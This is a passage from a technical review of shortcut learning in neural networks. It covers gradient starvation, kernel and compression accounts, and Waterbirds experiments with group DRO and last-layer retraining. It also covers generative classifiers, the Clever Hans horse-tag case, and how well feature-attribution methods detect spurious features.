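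Another remedy, last-layer retraining, assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. The separate groups of neurons support that assumption when λ is constant, but the theorem describes conditions under which the core feature stays suppressed.

### Gradient starvation

The idea that one feature can use up the error signal is older than the XOR analysis. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for what happens when one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only a few. The network soon classifies the examples correctly from the frequent feature, so the rarer one receives little gradient.

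*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues, extended the idea to features that a network learns at different speeds. In their simplest example, a network with 500 hidden units separates two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line can divide the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly lets a straight line divide the classes, and the network then uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several forms of regularisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

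Starvation also occurs in the last phase of the XOR problem, but it does not explain the earlier phases. The network learns the shortcut faster while the error signal is still close to full strength, because gradient descent can use the third bit immediately but the XOR bits only in combination. Starvation then widens the gap. In the shifted arrangement, the horizontal coordinate classifies every training point correctly, so the loss can fall almost to zero, whereas the minority examples in the XOR problem preserve some of the error signal.

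Hermann and colleagues object that the measure of a feature's "strength" in Pezeshki's theory mixes predictivity with availability. The XOR problem separates the two, because λ sets how well the shortcut predicts the label, while the number of bits in each feature largely determines how hard that feature is to extract.

### Accounts based on the neural tangent kernel

A different line of theory studies extremely wide networks, whose individual weights hardly move during training. The neural tangent kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. In the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed, and mathematicians can split the network's output into independent patterns called eigenfunctions. With squared error as the loss, the error in pattern i after time t is

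error_i(t) = e^(−ηκ_i t) × error_i(0)

where η is the learning rate and κ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue reaches the same relative accuracy in a tenth of the time.

Hermann and colleagues used this theory to explain the bias in their own experiments by comparing how sensitive a trained network is to rescaling each of two features. Linear networks had no preference for the larger feature. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units was more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where α is the amplification and μ increases with predictivity. With the μ values from the previous section's example, 1.28 and 1.04, amplifying the less predictive feature by a factor of more than about 1.24 would make the network more sensitive to it. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, since the difference first appears in the ninth derivative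 of their sensitivity measure. It also relies on an approximate kernel and on examples that cluster tightly around their class averages.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the assumption of tight clusters, because real images vary a good deal within each group. They analysed a linear network on data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Directions that point to large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight of a cluster's direction is, apart from its sign,

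π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and the imbalance almost vanishes.

This is compatible with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two groups measure different things. Hermann and colleagues ask whether a network reacts to amplification, which adds no information. Lim and colleagues describe the best linear fit to unbalanced data, and such a fit should give more weight to the larger clusters. Much of this reliance on larger clusters would not count as shortcut bias in the previous section's terms.

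Lim and colleagues also examined a penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to reduce gradient starvation. As the penalty gets stronger, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which still favours the shortcut. Preventing very confident outputs is therefore not enough to remove the preference for the shortcut, at least in a linear network.

They then measured availability in a ResNet-18 trained on bird photographs and celebrity portraits, using how closely a labelling aligned with the top eigenfunctions. In both cases, the shortcut labelling aligned better than the true one. This measure could help with the circularity in the previous section's portrait experiment, because it does not depend on how much the finished network uses a feature. However, they had identified the shortcut labellings by inspecting the network's predictions, so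 they did not predict in advance which shortcut the network would adopt.

In both the kernel accounts and the XOR analysis, the network learns the more available feature first, but features compete only in the XOR analysis. In the kernel equation above, each pattern has its own speed, and learning one does not slow another. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers with cross-entropy, and the weights grow far beyond their starting size, which allows the shortcut to suppress XOR.

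### The compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, leave the path of training aside and ask which rule describes the labels most briefly. Suppose someone wants to send N labels to a person who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a rule and then the information needed to correct its predictions:

total bits = bits for the rule + N × bits per label given the rule

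A shortcut takes fewer bits to describe than the core rule, but its errors take more bits to correct. In an invented example, the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and a perfect core rule takes 2,000. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, correcting it takes another 0.47 bits per label, so the core rule needs fewer bits in total after 1,900/0.47, or about 4,000, examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, correcting it takes only 0.08 bits per label, and the switch comes at about 23,500 examples. As in the XOR problem, the shortcut lasts longer when exceptions are rarer.

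The account also predicts a second switch, which the other explanations do not address. After more data has led the classifier to drop a simple shortcut, still more data could lead it to adopt a complicated one. If the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, a more complex but unreliable cue may predict the label better, and with enough data that improvement outweighs the cue's longer description.

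Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. The simple shortcut was a colour that correlated with the label. The complex cue was a watermark in the last column of pixels, which a network could use only by learning a collection of patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on digit shape, and in the watermark experiment they switched from digit shape to watermarks. Enlarging the collection of patterns delayed the switch to watermarks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

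That agreement is impressive, but the predictions rest on measured learning speeds rather than an independent definition of simplicity. Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits a rule requires by training networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, then adding up the excess loss until the networks had learned the rule. A simple rule is thus one that a network learns from few examples. The test shows that learning speeds measured separately can predict which feature dominates when several are present. It does not explain why networks learn colour faster than shape, whereas the XOR analysis does explain why one of its own two features is learned faster. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a single feature, so it predicts abrupt switches, but the trained networks switched gradually and used both features in between.

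## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds

Researchers can control every feature of digits, bit strings and drawn shapes, but these look little like the images people usually want to classify. Waterbirds, a dataset of real birds on substituted backgrounds, lets researchers keep some of that control. They have used it to distinguish the features a network has learned to detect from those that determine its answers.

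### How the images are composed

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from two existing collections. They cut birds out of the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs and pasted each one onto a scene from the Places collection. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show an ocean or a lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The task is to name the class of the bird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background:

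| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for such data, lists the four group sizes. They match the totals of 4,795 training images and 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues report. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the same four numbers but assigns them to the wrong groups, making landbirds on water the smallest group.

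In the validation and test sets, half of the images in each class have a land background and half have a water background. The background therefore conflicts with the bird's class in half of the test images.

### Worst-group accuracy and group-robust training

A network's errors on birds with atypical backgrounds barely lower its average accuracy on Waterbirds, because researchers weight each test group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about one percentage point.

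Sagawa and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. After 300 passes through Waterbirds, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. It had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Another network, which they stopped training after one pass, had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%.

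Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when that group's loss is high. This has limited effect on a network that can fit every training image, because all four losses then approach zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights. With this penalty, ordinary training fit the exceptions poorly and reached a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%.

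They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, because networks overfit small groups more easily. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The method needs a background label for every training image, so someone must already suspect that the network relies on the background.

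### Testing the birds without a background

Low worst-group accuracy has two possible explanations. The network may not have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this and still let the background override it. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished the two with a single-feature test that showed the same birds on plain grey. They trained pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, and one on the grey images alone (worst-group accuracy in per cent):

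| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

For a network trained on photographs with a 95% correlation between bird type and background, removing the background from the test images raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained with a perfect correlation, it rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. Both networks recognised isolated birds almost as well as a network trained only on isolated birds.

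Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit for a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose that positive numbers favour "waterbird", and that a gull contributes +2 and a forest −3. The sum is −1, so the network answers "landbird". With a grey background instead, only the gull's +2 counts, so the network answers "waterbird". The network therefore uses both bird and background to define the category, and the background can outweigh the bird.

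The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey images, so it could not learn the correlation from them, yet it scored just 75.2% when the backgrounds were restored. Unfamiliar clutter can evidently cause errors too. It is unlikely to explain most of the 95% network's errors, though, because that network was trained on real backgrounds, and the balanced network performed well on them.

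### Retraining the last layer

The same group then tested whether the bird could be recovered from the network's activations while the background was still in the picture. In a ResNet-50, the layers before the last turn each image into a list z of 2,048 numbers, and the last layer computes weighted sums of them. Their procedure, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training set, with its 95% correlation.
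2. Discard the last layer and freeze all other weights.
3. From the validation images, take the whole smallest group and equally many random images from each other group. The background no longer predicts the label.
4. Pass these images through the frozen layers and record z for each one.
5. Fit a logistic regression to these activations and the bird labels.

The logistic regression computes

p(waterbird) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

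and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to Σ|w_j|. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random selections and average the weights.

Suppose one combination of activations tracks the bird and another tracks the background. In the original training set, weight on either one lowers the loss for most images, so the last layer uses both. In the balanced set, the background matches the wrong label half the time. Weight on the background no longer helps, so a last layer fitted to this set relies on the bird instead.

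The fitted layer serves as a probe for the bird (a later section discusses the controls that probes need). It can also replace the discarded layer, which changes the network's category definition without changing the activations in any earlier layer. This replacement raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The lower average is expected because most of its weight comes from images on which the background is a reliable clue.

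The balanced images alone could not have taught the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all layers from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. A new last layer also raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% in a network that had seen no exceptions in its first round of training. Across different training settings, the original networks scored between 24.1% and 76.5%, but with new last layers they all scored between 88.0% and 93.1%. The settings changed how much the networks relied on the background far more than how well they represented the bird.

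Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the same test to group DRO. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for an ordinary network and 90.6% for a group DRO network. Retraining the last layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO had therefore mainly changed how the last layer weighted features and had hardly improved the representation of the bird.

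One of the probes fitted for the background reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, so the background can be read from such networks as well as the bird.

### Asking for the background

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks have a special preference for backgrounds by having a network name the background instead of the bird, which made the bird the spurious feature. With a 95% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. With a 100% correlation, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%.

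In the reversed task, a network classifying the background relied on the bird about as much as a network classifying the bird had relied on the background in the original task. The bird usually covers less of the picture, so size in pixels alone does not determine how much a network relies on a feature here, although larger size made a drawn circle more available in an earlier experiment. ImageNet pretraining may have made birds unusually easy to extract, since it trains networks to name objects, but the reversed task did not test this.

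### How much of the bird comes from pretraining

On Waterbirds, a network learns much of the core feature before it sees the dataset, so the retraining results are weaker evidence than they seem that networks learn this feature even when a shortcut is available. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer without training the other layers on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network whose other layers had also been trained on Waterbirds.

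For a larger network, ConvNeXt Large, training on Waterbirds made almost no difference (94.0% before and 94.3% after). The network was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which already includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as their main measure of how well a method learns features.

Kirichenko and colleagues' own runs without pretraining support that warning. When they trained the network from random weights, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%. Training a new last layer raised this only to 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute these low accuracies to the small number of training images.

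Results were better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 162,770 training images. The label was whether a person had blond hair, and gender was the spurious feature, since few of the blond people were men. A network trained from random weights improved from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new last layer. CelebA is therefore better evidence than Waterbirds that a network can learn a core feature from the same data that lead it to rely on a spurious one.

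### When decoding fails

Kirichenko and colleagues also used Shah and colleagues' two-part images, which show a digit above a car or truck, to test networks that had not been pretrained. The lower half defined the label. In two easier versions, the lower half showed a second digit (seven or nine) or a piece of clothing (coat or dress) instead.

To test what the networks encoded about the lower half, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the last activations, using images in which the two halves varied independently. Blacking out the upper digit would have been a poor test. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so an empty area resembles a one more, and the network might still have based its answer on the upper half.

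When the upper digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. The regression could still identify the second digit and the clothing well, but not the photograph reliably. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the upper digits alone, then fitted new last layers for the lower halves. These reached 92.5% for the second digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs. The network trained on both halves did clearly better only for the second digit, with 99%. Its high score for clothing is therefore weak evidence that it had learned about clothing, since a network trained only on digits did about as well.

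When 1% or 5% of the training examples were exceptions, the regression recovered the lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone, even for photographs. This fits the calculation in the previous section, in which exceptions preserve part of the error signal.

### Which layers encode the background and which forget the bird

Replacing a network's last layer can undo some of the damage from a shortcut, but this doesn't show how the earlier layers contributed. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) compared networks trained on clean images, which had random backgrounds, with networks trained on skewed images, which had backgrounds that nearly always matched the bird. They then built hybrid networks in which some layers learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones.

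In the simplest case, a network has two parts, an extractor (all layers but the last) and the last layer. Let E(a, b) be the error rate on clean test images when the extractor learned from data a and the last layer from data b. Two differences then measure what the skewed images did to the extractor:

encoding of the spurious feature = E(skewed, skewed) − E(clean, skewed)

forgetting of the core feature = E(skewed, clean) − E(clean, clean)

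In an invented example, a fully skewed network misclassifies 35% of images and a fully clean one misclassifies 5%. If a skewed last layer on a clean extractor misclassifies 15%, encoding accounts for 20 percentage points of error (35 − 15). If a clean last layer on a skewed extractor misclassifies 11%, forgetting, which is roughly the damage that retraining the last layer cannot repair, accounts for 6 points (11 − 5). The two figures come from different comparisons, so they need not add up to the total damage of 30 points.

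Tsoy and Konstantinov trained each hybrid alongside a clean or skewed network, because comparing separately trained networks would mix the effect of the data with other differences in training. At each step, both networks trained on the same batch of images, one on the clean version and the other on the skewed version. The researchers then copied the shared layers from the other network into the hybrid.

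Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each and tested them on Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10 images watermarked with a digit. No single block accounted for all the damage. Early layers contributed most to encoding the spurious feature, and later layers contributed most to forgetting the core feature. Each block's contribution varied considerably between datasets and architectures, so they doubt that one layer-by-layer remedy will work for all of them.

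This is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining on the pretrained ResNet-50. With a new last layer, that network reached 92.9%, about the same as the 91.9% for a network trained on balanced backgrounds, so the pretrained network had probably lost little information about birds. A network that loses more would need changes in earlier layers too.

### Generative classifiers

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need images with known backgrounds. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead changed what the network learns to predict. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how probable an image is given its label, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

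p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the random noise added to a picture. To classify a bird photograph, they added noise to it and ran the model once with the label "landbird" and once with "waterbird". They repeated this with different noise and chose the label that gave the smaller average prediction error.

They trained all networks from scratch and used no group labels, even for choosing training settings. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier had an average accuracy of 96.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 88.8% and 32.2% for the best ordinary classifier. Last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of only 31.6%, though without group labels it could balance the classes but not the backgrounds.

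Li and colleagues attribute the generative network's advantage to its learning signal. Once a discriminative network has learned the background, it has little gradient left for learning the bird, a problem called gradient starvation. A generative network must model the whole image, so the bird still affects its loss. Li and colleagues measured the gradients on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The discriminative model's gradient on majority examples soon vanished, while the generative model's gradient stayed similar for majority and minority examples and rose slightly.

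Modelling the input helped only when the model did so separately for each label. A text model trained to predict both the comment and its label, but without using the label to predict the comment, had a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, against 35.7% for predicting the label alone and 61.4% for the generative classifier. This suggests that the generative classifier's advantage did not come simply from learning better features in general.

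Learning both features does not determine how much weight each one gets. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative classifier that describes each class with a bell curve. For independent features, LDA gives each one a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. In their artificial data, the core feature has averages of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the spurious feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise, the weights are

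core: 2 / 0.15² ≈ 88.9

spurious: 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4

The core feature gets 20 times as much weight because it varies little within each class. If its standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to about 5.6, and the advantage almost disappears. In Li and colleagues' simulations with this noisier feature, LDA did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the minority groups. A generative classifier therefore gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them.

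The title of their paper overstates the Waterbirds results. The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was still 17 points below its average. It was also about what one would expect from a discriminative network with the same average accuracy, since the results for both kinds of classifier lay on the same trend line. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning better from 4,795 images, rather than from any special resistance to shortcuts. CelebA and CivilComments provide better evidence of such resistance, because there the generative classifiers had higher worst-group accuracy than discriminative ones with the same average. Li and colleagues also say that classifying each input currently takes an impractical amount of computation, especially with diffusion models, which need many passes through the network for every candidate label.

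## Horse photographs with a source tag, and what attribution methods detect

Waterbirds was built with a deliberately chosen spurious feature, so its makers knew which test would reveal it. When nobody has planted a feature, researchers first have to find out which one a classifier uses. The best-known case where feature attribution did this involved the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object.

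*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on these photographs. One was a Fisher-vector model, an older, non-neural type of image classifier. It describes small patches of the picture with fixed formulas, summarises the patches in each area, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on PASCAL VOC. The two did about equally well on horses, with an average precision (a score for ranking horse pictures above the rest) of 80.5% for the Fisher-vector model and 81.6% for the network.

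Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by its attribution score. The network's highest scores were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's were on a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. The dataset's makers had gathered the images automatically from Flickr, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes, and researchers had used them for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

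A heatmap only suggests that a classifier relies on a feature, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher-vector model's classification changed from "car" to "horse". They show only a few such edits, but across the test set the Fisher-vector model also found a larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the network found about the same share in both.

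Researchers call such a classifier a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face.

The comparison does not show that neural networks resist such shortcuts. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so it could already recognise horse-like animals before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. It also used a later edition of PASCAL VOC. The Fisher-vector model was not pretrained, and it summarised each area of the picture separately, which made a mark in a fixed corner easy to extract. It used context for other classes too. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane.

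### Clustering the heatmaps

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye takes a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the pattern of links, and show the groups to a person.

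The estimate in the last step uses a matrix L = D − W. The entry of W for two heatmaps is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise, and D lists how many links each heatmap has. If the heatmaps form three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues of L are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

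SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector model's horse heatmaps. In one group, the scores lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, they lay on the tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. Clustering the photographs themselves did not isolate the tag, which covers very few pixels.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut that manual inspection had missed. The network needs square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the margins of each picture by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

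SpRAy compares where the high scores lie, so it suited both shortcuts, which occupied fixed places. It would probably be less useful for a shortcut that appears in a different place in every picture.

### How attribution methods compute their scores

Let f(x) be a model's score for one class, and let x_j be one part of the input, such as a pixel. The plain gradient, ∂f/∂x_j, is the rate at which the score changes when x_j changes slightly. Heatmaps usually show its absolute value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by x_j, which gives each part's exact contribution if f is a weighted sum of the parts.

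Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline b, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight path from b to x:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + s(x − b)) ds

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference that the whole picture makes.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the layers. If neuron i contributes z_ij to neuron j, it receives a proportional share of j's relevance R_j:

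R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

For example, a neuron with relevance 3 that received contributions of 4 and 2 passes back 2 and 1. In this basic form of the rule, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to f(x). Several variants treat negative contributions differently.

Grad-CAM works with a late convolutional layer instead of single pixels. Such a layer contains a stack of coarse maps A^k, each of which records where some pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a map to get a weight α_k, then computes

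heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. It therefore marks regions that raise the score, but without fine detail.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The calculation starts from a baseline and adds the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's value is the average change in the output when it is added. Ten features have 3.6 million possible orders, so programs such as SHAP approximate the average.

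### A function on which two methods disagree

Suppose that a classifier's score for "horse" depends on how clearly a picture shows a horse's shape, h, and a source tag, t, both between 0 and 1:

f(h, t) = min(1, h + t)

Either feature alone is enough for the full score. In a photograph with both, h and t are 1 and the score is 1. Lowering either feature slightly leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are 0, and gradient-times-input assigns 0 to both the shape and the tag.

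Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the shape and the tag can be added to a baseline with neither. The feature added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 for each, because the score rises during the first half of the path and then stays flat.

Gradient-times-input and the Shapley values agree when the features are fainter. At h = 0.3 and t = 0.4, the score is 0.7, and both methods give 0.3 to the shape and 0.4 to the tag. They disagree once the score has reached its maximum and small changes in the features no longer affect it.

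A single number per feature cannot predict the results of both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits. Removing the tag from a photograph with a clear horse leaves the score at 1, which fits the tag's gradient of 0 but not its Shapley value of 0.5. Pasting the tag onto a picture without a horse raises the score from 0 to 1, so the tag matters, as its Shapley value suggests but its gradient does not.

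### Planted backgrounds and altered weights

Researchers found the horse tag because a heatmap happened to reveal it, but this one case does not show how often heatmaps miss shortcuts or suggest false ones. To measure those error rates, researchers need models whose features they already know. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

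Researchers compared the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods with a mask that assigned all relevance to the background. The similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second mask, which was easier to match because it drew on each method's own heatmap of the empty background. Most of the methods detected the shortcut, but less completely than these higher scores suggest.

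Another test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer. The heatmaps of several methods hardly changed, even though the upper layers no longer held anything the network had learned. These methods included guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back, and some variants of LRP. A heatmap can therefore look sensible without reflecting how the upper layers use the features.

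Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. When the heatmaps used plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the background model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with other defects more firmly, mainly because those models made visibly wrong predictions.

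### Hand X-rays with a tag, stripes or blur

Researchers also use heatmaps to check medical classifiers, including those in the next section. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such checks reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They mainly used classifiers that sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development. They added one of three signals to the training images of the pre-puberty stage: a hospital's tag ("MGH"), a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

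To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to another class. A model counted as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for every signal. They then compared the heatmaps of images containing the signal with a mask that marked only the signal:

| Signal and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
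|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands with tag, model relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands with tag, normal model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs with tag, model relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs with tag, normal model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands with blur, model relies on blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the hand model relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the model did not. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in normal models than in spurious ones, so a highlighted tag there was almost no evidence of whether the model used it. Guided backpropagation found the tag most reliably in spurious models but also produced the most false alarms. This fits the earlier test, where its heatmaps hardly depended on the upper layers.

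The attribution methods largely missed the blur. An appendix table gives much higher similarities for it (0.49 to 0.92) under another name, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A gap is still to be expected, because a heatmap marks places and blur is a property of the whole background. Even a perfect heatmap would show only that the background matters, and the viewer would have to work out that the reason was its sharpness.

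Heatmaps are harder to use for finding a signal that nobody suspects. A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the picture contains one and the heatmap explains the score of the class that goes with the tag. Someone who suspects the tag can choose such a picture, but others may inspect only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing heatmaps from spurious and normal models on images without the signal. For the tag on hand X-rays, the heatmaps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation.

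They conclude that the methods would not alert a user. The lower figures support this only weakly, since by their own scale such figures mean that the heatmaps looked rather different. But a user normally has no clean model to compare against, and a difference elsewhere in the picture would not point to a missing tag.

The tag in the horse photographs was easier to detect. Nobody suspected it, but it was visible, stayed near the bottom of the picture, and appeared in one in five horse photographs. Anyone who looked at a few dozen horse heatmaps was likely to come across it.

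Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation fits a linear probe for a concept that the user defines with example images, then measures how sensitive a class score is to that concept. When users tested for the signals, the method detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The scores for other concepts did not reveal untested signals. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It could reveal a signal if the test image contained it and the user knew what to look for.

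In a second user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers. Only one of the two groups knew about possible spurious signals. For models that relied on a spurious signal, the uninformed group's median rating was 4 out of 5 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made people slightly more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the models. In the informed group, only concept activation lowered the median to 2.

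### Impossibility theorems

Better heatmaps may not solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two properties many researchers consider desirable limit what a method can detect. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

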